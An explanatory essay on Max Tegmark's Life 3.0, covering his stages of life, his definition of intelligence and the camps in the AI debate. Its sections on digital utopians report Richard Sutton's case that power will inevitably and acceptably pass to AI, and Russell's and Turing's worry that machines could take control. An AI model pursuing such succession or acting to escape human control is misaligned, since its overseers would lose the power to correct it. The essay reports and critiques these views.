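# Max Tegmark's three stages of life and three camps in the AI debate

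## Tegmark's definitions of life, its three stages and intelligence

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark, is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future of life. According to Impett's *New Left Review* essay *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark left Stockholm for California, finished a doctorate on the early universe at Berkeley in 1994 and has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2003. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he still leads. *Life 3.0* was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Barack Obama named it one of his favourite books of 2018. Its first chapter is organised around two classifications. Tegmark sorts living things into three stages by how far they can redesign themselves, and he sorts the people who argue about advanced AI into three camps, which disagree about when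 the third stage will come and whether to welcome it. Both classifications depend on his definitions of life and intelligence.

### A definition of life with room for machines

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. Some proposed definitions require living things to consist of cells, but Tegmark objects that this might exclude future intelligent machines and extraterrestrial civilizations. He therefore defines life very broadly, as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". On his account, life replicates information rather than matter. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges existing atoms in the same pattern as the original and creates no new ones. He then restates the definition in computing terms, describing life as a self-replicating information-processing system whose information determines both its behaviour and the blueprint for its body. He calls the body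 hardware, and the algorithms and knowledge that a creature uses to decide what to do software.

In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for *Physics Today*, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) objected that it was not obvious how a bacterium meets Tegmark's definition of life, while an electronic thermostat, which plainly processes information, should meet it. The definition's replication requirement answers most of this objection, because bacteria replicate and thermostats do not. Keating includes replication in his own paraphrase of the definition but seems to overlook it when he discusses the thermostat.

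He does have a related point, though, because Tegmark never says how much help a replicator may have. Thermostats are replicated too, in the sense that people in factories make many copies from one design. A computer virus needs less help. It spreads from machine to machine without losing complexity, so it seems to meet the short definition, but it fails the longer one because nothing in its code specifies how to build a computer. The two versions therefore give different results for a purely digital replicator, which is awkward because Tegmark widened the definition to include machines.

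### The three stages

Bacteria are Tegmark's example of Life 1.0. Many have a sugar sensor and whip-like flagella for swimming, and they reverse the flagella to change direction when the sensor detects less sugar than it did a couple of seconds earlier. Their DNA specifies the sensor, the flagella and this rule, which the bacteria never learned. Both the hardware (the sensor and flagella) and the software (the rule) evolved through natural selection over many generations.

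Humans are Life 2.0 because their hardware evolved but they design much of their software by learning. For example, a pupil whose school offers French and Spanish chooses which to learn. In Ask Biologist's podcast interview *Life 3.0*, Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, said he had decided to install "an English-speaking module". Learned software can change quickly. Bacteria repeatedly exposed to antibiotics may evolve resistance over generations, whereas a girl who finds out that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts the same day. People can also pass on what they learn through speech, writing and printing, which is why human knowledge has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years while human DNA has changed relatively little.

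Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. Tegmark illustrates this with things Life 2.0 cannot do, such as live for a million years or acquire a brain a thousand times bigger. He dates the first stage to about 4 billion years ago and the second to about 100,000 years ago. He wrote in 2017 that the third did not yet exist on Earth, though many AI researchers thought it might arrive within the century.

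### The storage argument

Tegmark explains why learning after birth matters so much by comparing how much information DNA and synapses can store. Human DNA holds about 1 gigabyte, barely enough for a film download. The synapses, the connections between neurons, hold roughly 100 terabytes, or 100,000 times as much. He concludes that no infant could be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams, because the information would not fit into the DNA. People have to learn most of their skills after birth, and a species that can acquire software this way is not limited to what its genome can store.

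The arithmetic about wiring is correct, and the neuroscientist Zador (2019) makes a similar calculation in *A critique of pure learning*. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ synapses each, so about $10^{14}$ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The full wiring diagram therefore needs about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, or 460 terabytes, far more than a one-gigabyte genome can hold.

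But Zador draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the gap. A genome doesn't need to list connections if it can encode rules for growing them, and a short rule can wire up a very large number of neurons. Animals have a great deal of skill at birth. For example, colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. So the gap between DNA and synapses shows that the genome cannot specify every synapse, but we can't work out from the two storage figures how much skill its rules can encode.

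English is a poor example, because what a speaker has to learn seems to fit easily in a gigabyte. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that amount by adding up the information in speech sounds, word forms, word meanings, word frequencies and syntax. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it word meanings, and their upper bound is about 41 million bits, or 5 megabytes. A gigabyte could hold the best guess more than 600 times over. They also cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who used people's performance on memory tasks to estimate the functional capacity of human memory at around $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, which would also fit. Landauer's figure has its critics, but the gap between 125 megabytes and 100 terabytes suggests that Tegmark is comparing what DNA holds with what synapses could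 hold in principle, and a brain may use a great many synapses to remember one fact.

A cruder check on the 100-terabyte figure uses the rate at which people process information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving or remembering process task-relevant information at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person who never slept would process roughly 0.7 gigabytes in eighteen years. The rate excludes sensory information that makes no difference to the task, so this total doesn't measure the size of a memory. It does suggest that 100 terabytes is a poor guide to how much an adult has learned.

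The genome's storage capacity therefore doesn't rule out a newborn who speaks English. A better reason is that natural selection works far too slowly to write a language into the genome before the language changes. English is only about fifteen centuries old and is still changing. Tegmark could have relied on this reason alone, since he already contrasts slow genetic change with quick learning.

### Fuzzy cases, and what "designed" means

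Tegmark acknowledges that the stages blur into one another. He would class mice as 1.1, because they learn many things but not enough to develop language, and most of what a mouse learns dies with it. Humans with pacemakers, artificial knees and false teeth might count as 2.1. Keating found the decimals irritating and asked whether there was any difference between Life 3.1 and Life 3.1415. The extra tenth stands for a little learning in mice but a little hardware in humans, so the decimals are not on one scale and shouldn't be read as measurements.

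The mouse raises a bigger difficulty. If learning is enough to move a creature beyond the first stage, a mouse that has learned a maze should be well into the second. It falls short because it cannot pass on what it has learned. Tegmark calls the second stage "cultural", so he seems to require both learning and transmission, but in his official summary he mentions only the design of software.

"Designed" is a strange word for much of that software. Tegmark's list of it includes walking and recognising friends as well as reading and arithmetic. Teachers plan arithmetic lessons, but nobody plans how a toddler comes to walk or how a two-year-old picks up the grammar of the language spoken at home. Zador points out that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, using circuitry that is partly inborn. Tegmark is more careful in the caption to his diagram of the stages, where he writes that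 Life 1.0 cannot redesign itself during its lifetime and changes only over generations, while Life 2.0 can redesign much of its software. This distinguishes change within a lifetime from change across generations, so "designed" means little more than "acquired after birth". That seems the best reading, since it doesn't require a planner. It also makes the story of life gradually taking charge of itself somewhat less grand.

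Artificial neural networks don't fit the old pair of words any better. Programmers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Zador suggests that training combines the roles of evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

### Whether the AI of 2026 is Life 3.0

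Current AI is not Life 3.0, though it meets more of the conditions than anything did in 2017. AI systems now play a real part in designing both software and hardware. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code used to build their successors, and engineers use them to help design chips.

A model with the right access can copy its weights onto a second computer, but it cannot make that computer. Turning a chip design into a working data centre takes mines, chip factories, power stations and construction crews, all run by people. The two versions of Tegmark's definition of life again differ here, since a program that copied itself unaided might meet the short version but would fail the long one. Its weights determine how it behaves, but they neither build the machine it runs on nor contain instructions for building it.

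There is also a less obvious gap on the software side. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Tegmark, reports a score of zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what is learned. A model whose weights stay fixed after release changes only from one version to the next, so in that respect it is closer to the bacterium than to the schoolchild. One could reply that we should consider the whole succession of models, in which each generation helps to write the next. On that view, the redesign of software is well under way, with human staff still taking part, but the hardware gap remains.

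Tegmark's own account allows for an in-between condition of this kind. A machine crosses the threshold he calls universal intelligence when it is good enough at designing AI that, given time and resources, it can make itself as good as any other intelligent being at any goal. He says only that such a machine has the potential to develop into Life 3.0. It could work out how to build a robot factory, but it would still have to get the factory built.

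### Intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals

Tegmark describes a symposium where a panel of leading AI researchers argued at length over how to define intelligence and reached no agreement. His own definition is "ability to accomplish complex goals". He wants it to be broad enough to include the rival definitions, since understanding, problem solving and learning are all goals that someone might have. He deliberately leaves "complex" vague. Toddlers who can say ten words, or five hundred, have some ability to speak, and he sees little use in deciding how many words they must be able to say before that ability begins.

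Tegmark's definition of intelligence is neutral about goals. Someone who uses great skill to harm others counts as no less intelligent than someone who uses it to help. The goals also don't have to originate with the system. Tegmark imagines a household robot with no goals of its own whose owner asks for an Italian dinner. The robot looks up recipes, finds the supermarket, pays the cashier and grates the Parmesan. It has adopted its owner's goal and broken it into smaller ones, which he thinks most people would call intelligent.

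Intelligence can also be narrow or broad. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. Google DeepMind's program DQN played dozens of Atari games. With enough training, a healthy child can get fairly good at any game, language or trade. Tegmark defines general intelligence as the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

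Tegmark argues that a single number such as an IQ can't measure intelligence, because there are many goals. One program is more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Invented scores out of 100 illustrate this.

| Program | Chess | Go | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-only | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Go-only | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Two-game | 95 | 95 | 0 |
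| All-rounder | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The chess-only and Go-only programs cannot be ranked, because each beats the other at one game. The two-game program outranks them both. Most people would call the all-rounder the most intelligent of the four, but it outranks none of the others, because it is worse at chess than the chess-only program and worse at Go than the Go-only program. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, and fewer pairs can be ranked as the list of goals grows. If the scores of two programs were independent and random, with no ties, the chance that one of them outranked the other on $n$ goals would be $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten goals. Real abilities tend to rise together, so some pairs can be ranked in practice, but a program that is worse than another at even one goal cannot outrank it.

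This matters for today's models because their skills are uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gave each model up to 10 points in each, with 10 representing a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored higher than the older GPT-4 in seven domains and tied with it in three. At that level of detail, it outranks GPT-4 under Tegmark's rule, though a finer list of tasks might include one at which GPT-4 was better. The adult scores 10 in every domain by definition and so outranks GPT-5. That result is partly an artefact of the scale, which stops at the adult's level, even though the same paper says that current models are far better than people at some specific tasks. Without that ceiling, neither would outrank the other. Whether such a model is more intelligent than a human therefore has no answer under Tegmark's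 definition, and won't have one as long as people are better at even one task.

His definition of AGI has the same structure and is very demanding. A system that proved theorems beyond any mathematician would fall short of AGI if it could not remember last week's conversation as well as an ordinary adult does. Somewhat surprisingly, Tegmark also co-authored a paper that adds ten domain scores into one total, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A total of 100% is consistent with his earlier view, since only a system that matches an ordinary adult in every domain can reach it. Totals below 100% depend on the decision to weight all ten domains equally, and two models with the same total may have very different gaps.

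### Two rival definitions

Ten years before *Life 3.0*, two AI researchers had accepted much the same idea of intelligence and drawn a complete ranking from it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, in their sense, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so a chess game is one and so is a maze. Their measure of an agent $\pi$ is

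$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, and this weighting builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

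Every weight is positive, so a program that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in one has a larger sum. If Tegmark's goals are read as environments, the formula therefore never contradicts his ranking, and it also ranks programs that he leaves unranked. For example, a program that plays only Go scores higher than one that plays only chess if Go takes a shorter program to describe than chess does. Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue and to a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, repeats the best of them 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner scores higher because it picks up easy regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue does well in one complicated environment with a tiny weight.

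A measure this complete has two drawbacks. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so an agent's true score can only be approximated. The ranking is also only as good as its weights, and someone who cares about curing cancer has no obvious reason to give that task less weight because the human body takes a long program to describe. Tegmark avoids having to defend any weights by refusing to rank the chess and Go programs, though his refusal can look like evasion.

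François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks both approaches measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can give a system skill without making it intelligent, either by building in the solution by hand or by supplying unlimited training data. Given enough examples, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game, but it couldn't handle anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, adjusted for how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge both score 95 at chess, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million, Tegmark's definition rates them equal at chess, but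 Chollet's rates the first as far more intelligent.

Tegmark can answer that learning is a goal, and he lists it under general intelligence. But he relies on learning more than his definition reflects. When he calls human intelligence uniquely broad, his evidence is that a child can get good at almost anything with training. That describes what she could learn to do, and her intelligence is not very broad if measured by what she can do now.

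Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter want. He argues that human minds are specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to measure machines over the range of tasks that matter to humans. Tegmark would presumably resist some of this, because he told Ask A Biologist that he hates "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that only things made of cells or carbon can be smart. But their disagreement is limited. Chollet accepts that very different intelligences could exist and doubts only that anyone could measure them without comparing them with humans, and Tegmark's definition of AGI also relies on a comparison with humans.

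It is doubtful that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue whose title echoes Chollet's, accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole of so broad a concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds that performance tests risk letting existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's approach risks measuring an aptitude for the kind of abstract puzzle he uses as a test. The objection to performance tests hardly applies to Tegmark's definition of AGI, which requires human-level performance on every cognitive task. It does apply to his definition of intelligence, under which a chess program is already quite intelligent. That loose definition is defensible in a book about what machines may do to the world, because a system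 that can design a pathogen is dangerous however many examples it needed to learn how.

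## The three camps and the case each makes

Tegmark expects that Life 3.0, if it comes, will come through AGI, or human-level AI. In chapter 1 of the book, he maps the disagreement about such AI in a diagram (figure 1.2), which he credits partly to the blogger Tim Urban. The diagram divides people into four groups by when, if ever, they expect human-level AI to arrive and whether they think it will be good for humanity.

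| Group | When will it arrive? | Will it be good? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians | Mostly within 20 to 100 years | Almost certainly | Welcome it and leave it free |
| Techno-skeptics | Not for hundreds of years | Too early to ask | Work on nearer problems |
| Beneficial-AI movement | Quite possibly this century | Only if people work for it | Start safety research |
| Luddites | No date given | No | Oppose AI |

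The chapter presents arguments from only the first three groups. Tegmark writes that these schools all deserve to be taken seriously because each includes a number of world-leading experts. The Luddites, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, appear in the diagram and in one sentence of its caption, but the chapter gives them no spokesman or argument. Tegmark therefore judges whether a school is serious by who belongs to it. That is a reasonable way to keep a chapter short, but an argument that AI will turn out badly could be sound even if no famous researcher had made it yet.

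### Digital utopians

Tegmark's leading utopian is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who argued about AI with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Tegmark reports in chapter 1 that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. Page believed that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that fear of AI would delay this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", accusing him of treating some life forms as inferior merely because they were silicon-based.

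The charge of speciesism is the strongest part of Page's case. If what matters about a mind is what it thinks and feels, what it is made of shouldn't count against it. But this shows only that digital minds could matter as much as human ones, not that they would treat humans well, which was what Musk had asked. The argument also depends on whether machines would be conscious, a question Page had dismissed as a red herring when he spoke to Tegmark over dinner. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing is hard to count as a triumph for life, and Tegmark writes in the same chapter that a universe without awareness would be a gigantic waste of space.

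Musk has since given a harsher version. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit, and Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the company's origin to Page's insult. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk was recalling a private quarrel as a litigant, and Tegmark wasn't quite neutral either, since Musk had pledged money for FLI's research programme six months before the party. The difference between the two versions matters because the diagram concerns whether AI will be good *for humanity*. In Tegmark's version Page thinks it will be, while in Musk's he rejects the question because he doesn't judge AI by what happens to humans.

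Tegmark traces digital utopianism to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* inspired a generation of its supporters, and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who continued and refined it. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would in time outgrow their parents. Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, expects people to merge with their machines. His version is easier to call good for humanity because humans would still be there to benefit.

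Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial, error and reward), has made the fullest recent case. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
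4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

So power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented. The first step could change, but Sutton wants it to stay true. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. If governments rejected this advice, agreed to stop short of superintelligence and could enforce the agreement, the third step would fail and succession would no longer be inevitable.

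Even a sound argument for inevitability would give nobody a reason to be pleased, but Sutton gives separate reasons for pride. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars and from planets to life, and is now moving from things that replicate to things that are designed. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers would know and could change it, though that hardly describes today's trained neural networks. Sutton adds that future AIs may not replicate at all, in which case they would not meet Tegmark's definition of life and could not be its next stage.

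His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps and still wasn't reassured. Patel said that calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle much, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would be happy to hand them the future. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He thought humanity's record was poor enough to make change welcome, and warned against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first". But he conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, even though he thinks succession will happen whether or not people consent.

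Sutton also allows that some possible outcomes are bad, so he is much less certain than the utopians in the caption to Tegmark's diagram, who regard a good outcome as virtually guaranteed. His position is closer to an attitude than a forecast. In a 2023 talk on "AI succession", summarised by Clark (2023) in *Import AI 340*, he did not claim that machines would harm anyone, and he expected that people could arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. It is hard to say how many people in the field agree with him. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes being untroubled by AI pushing humanity aside as a niche position with influential believers.

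### Techno-skeptics

The camp's best-known line comes from Andrew Ng, who had recently been chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. He compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Crowding on Mars is very far off, and it would come gradually enough for settlers to notice and respond. Ng told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow AI's progress. Tegmark adds in chapter 1 that Ng does care about AI safety but gives priority to short-term problems because he expects human-level AI later.

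Ng's more recent statements are harder to explain by timing alone. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he also regards the warnings as a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. In the same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suggested that the AI leaders who warn of one have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). A company may well exaggerate a danger to win favourable rules, but the danger could still be real. Huang's motives can be questioned too, since Nvidia earns its money from the chips that AI companies buy. His estimate is also an answer to the diagram's second question, so someone could share it and still expect superhuman AI next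 year.

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor and the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes the more careful case. At a birthday party in December 2014, he told Tegmark he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark emailed afterwards to ask whether he meant 99%, and Brooks answered, "No wimpy 99%". Tegmark was born in 1967, so Brooks's forecast covered the next several decades, much less than the hundreds of years Tegmark attributes to the camp.

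On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already published. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, fit that description, though he says he had no idea that LLMs would be the next big thing. He had also hoped that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in wide use by 2025, and thinks this has not happened. He thinks popular hype about AI is at its peak, and wilder than in any cycle he has seen in fifty years in the field.

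Most of Brooks's remaining AI forecasts are about machines that operate around people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) gives 2030 as the earliest date for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, and 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He does not expect a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. He had also predicted that robots that can help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and robots that carry parcels from the van to inside the front door would not arrive before 2028. In July 2026 he judged both forecasts early, because he saw no prospect of either kind of robot arriving in the time left.

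Most of these forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easier to get right. If Brooks predicts a robot no earlier than 2028, he is right whether it arrives in 2029 or 2129. He also has a category for developments that seem to have happened much sooner than he expected, but not in the form that companies promised. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, because remote staff still advise the cars when they get stuck. His point about Waymo is fair, but he is still judging his own forecasts.

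Brooks's general argument is stronger than his score. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that people tend to confuse. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The first computational models of neurons, for example, date from 1943, some eighty years before LLMs. Hype can grow in months. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 such cars were still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. He thinks people go wrong when they see research moving at the speed of hype and expect the economy to follow.

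When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the usual mistake of thinking "this time is different", and accused the reader of wanting to live in a chosen generation. He offered no evidence about their length. His time scales are a good reason to doubt that humanoid robots will soon fill people's homes, but they are a weaker answer to fears about what a single capable system might do. Such a system wouldn't need hands or fifty years of deployment, and today's coding models are already useful without either.

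### The beneficial-AI movement

Tegmark's example of the third camp is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. When they met in a Paris café in June 2014, Russell told Tegmark that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level AI this century was a real possibility. He was hopeful but did not think a good outcome was guaranteed. He thought some of the questions that had to be answered first were so hard that researchers should start on them right away to have answers in time.

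This argument depends less on an early date than it may seem. Suppose that the safety problems take thirty years to solve, and that experts can recognise human-level AI as imminent only ten years ahead. Anyone who waits for the signs will start twenty years too late, whether the AI arrives in 2050 or 2150. Waiting is safe only for someone who is sure of the date or expects a long and obvious approach, as with crowding on Mars. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* adds a comparison with home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. But insurance pays out after a fire, while safety research is supposed to prevent harm, so early research is worthwhile only if it will apply to the systems that people eventually build. A techno-skeptic can reasonably doubt that it will, especially when nobody knows what those systems will look like. This doubt weakens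 once researchers have capable models to study.

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell also explains why he thinks the problem is hard. He quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell argues that humans have power over the world because of their intelligence, so more intelligent systems would have more power, and he asks how people could keep power over them. By January 2026 he wanted much more than research. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies on the way to AGI should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people, though he granted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. A developer could accept his 2014 argument about when to begin work and still oppose having to prove this before going ahead.

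Turing and the mathematician Irving J. Good had voiced this kind of concern decades before 2014, but in the years before FLI most of the work on it came from a few people outside mainstream AI research, among them Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Tegmark writes that many of the worried AI researchers he knew kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. His co-founders at FLI were his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty people came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house, and broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream.

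Their main tool was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organisers banned the media, chose a beach resort, charged nothing (Tallinn paid) and picked the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Russell helped bring in leading AI researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The guests ranged from Yudkowsky to Sutton, who defended digital utopianism there. They disagreed about a great deal but still produced an open letter that over 8,000 people eventually signed. Its gist was that AI should aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence, and it included a detailed list of research topics.

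Tegmark calls the consensus remarkable. It was certainly useful, since it made the subject respectable and came with funding for a research programme, which Musk pledged at the conference. But the letter contained little that anyone would reject. A person can want AI to be beneficial whether they think it is fifty or five hundred years away, and signers did not have to take a view on how large the danger was or what to do if the research failed.

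### Where the camps agree

Utopians and techno-skeptics agree that nobody should worry about superhuman AI now, but their reasons conflict. The skeptics are calm because they think human-level AI is centuries away, which would leave no digital minds to benefit from Page's plea to let them be free. If it is only a few decades away, the skeptics would need the utopians' confidence to stay calm. Tegmark remarks that the two camps agree on little else, and that skeptics like to mock the utopians' hopes as "the rapture of the geeks". But Page and Ng also both saw the worriers themselves as a problem, Page because he feared that AI paranoia would delay the digital utopia, and Ng because he feared that worry about AI risk would slow progress.

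Utopians and the beneficial-AI movement agree that human-level AI could well come this century. Sutton and Russell also agree that the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the power. Russell sees this as the problem to solve before anyone builds such beings, while Sutton sees it as a reason to accept them. They disagree about how much humans are entitled to keep control and what would count as a good future if humans lost it, and more evidence about what AI can do would not settle that.

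Techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement have more in common than their disagreements suggest. Neither assumes that AI will turn out well by itself. Brooks wants LLMs surrounded by "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and much of that work would resemble safety research. On Tegmark's account, Ng differs from the movement only in his longer timeline, which implies that he should agree with it if he starts to expect human-level AI soon. That may be too simple, given what Ng now says about the motives behind warnings about AI.

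Each of the three camps includes people who doubt LLMs. Russell suspects that they may be a detour on the way to AGI, and Brooks stresses that they produce things that sound like answers. Sutton calls them a "dead end" for superintelligence because he thinks truly intelligent agents must keep learning from experience after release, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Yet he remains sure that superintelligence is coming. Even if LLMs fail, the timeline still depends on how long it takes to find another method.

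Like the Luddites, the beneficial-AI movement thinks that AI could end very badly, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has distinguished the two camps. When the ITIF, a think tank, called people such as Musk and Bill Gates Luddites, FLI replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that by this standard Turing would be one too. It insisted that the movement's goal was not to slow down AI research but to ensure that it could continue, a position that FLI later changed.

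## The myths about AI risk, tested against what has happened since

Tegmark thought that much of the quarrel between the camps was unnecessary. His first chapter lists common myths about advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute also publishes the list on a web page. He meant it to clear away "pseudo-controversies", in which people misunderstand one another, and leave time for questions that divide even the experts. His examples of such questions include what AI will do to jobs, whether to build lethal autonomous weapons, and whether humans will control intelligent machines.

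| Myth | Tegmark's correction |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable | Nobody knows, and people have overhyped AI before |
| Superintelligence by 2100 is impossible | Nobody knows, and no law of physics forbids it |
| Worriers think it is only years away | Most expect it to take decades, but safety research may take as long |
| Only Luddites worry | Many leading AI researchers worry too |
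| The worry is that AI will turn evil or conscious | The worry is competent AI whose goals conflict with ours |
| Robots are the main danger | Misaligned intelligence is, and it needs only an internet connection |
| Machines can't have goals | A heat-seeking missile has one |
| Machines can't control humans | Humans control tigers by being smarter |

Some of these myths are about the world, such as whether machines can have goals. Others are about what worried people believe, and corrections to these can go out of date because those people change their minds. This has happened to the correction about their timelines.

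### When superintelligence might come

Tegmark uses failed forecasts to argue against certainty in either direction about technological progress. John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed that ten men could make a significant advance on machine language, abstraction and self-improvement in the summer of 1956. In the same year, Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". Such examples are easy to find after the event, and they show only that eminent people can be confidently wrong. Tegmark has a better reply to the claim that superhuman AI is physically impossible. A brain consists of ordinary particles arranged so that they compute, and no known law stops people from arranging particles to compute better, though this doesn't establish when they might do it.

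His evidence on the date is a poll of AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, who estimated when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. The median answer is 2055 in the book but 2045 on the Future of Life Institute's web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The page also reports that most of them guessed a date before 2060, which fits either median. The discrepancy matters little to Tegmark's point that the researchers disagreed, since some of them guessed hundreds of years or more.

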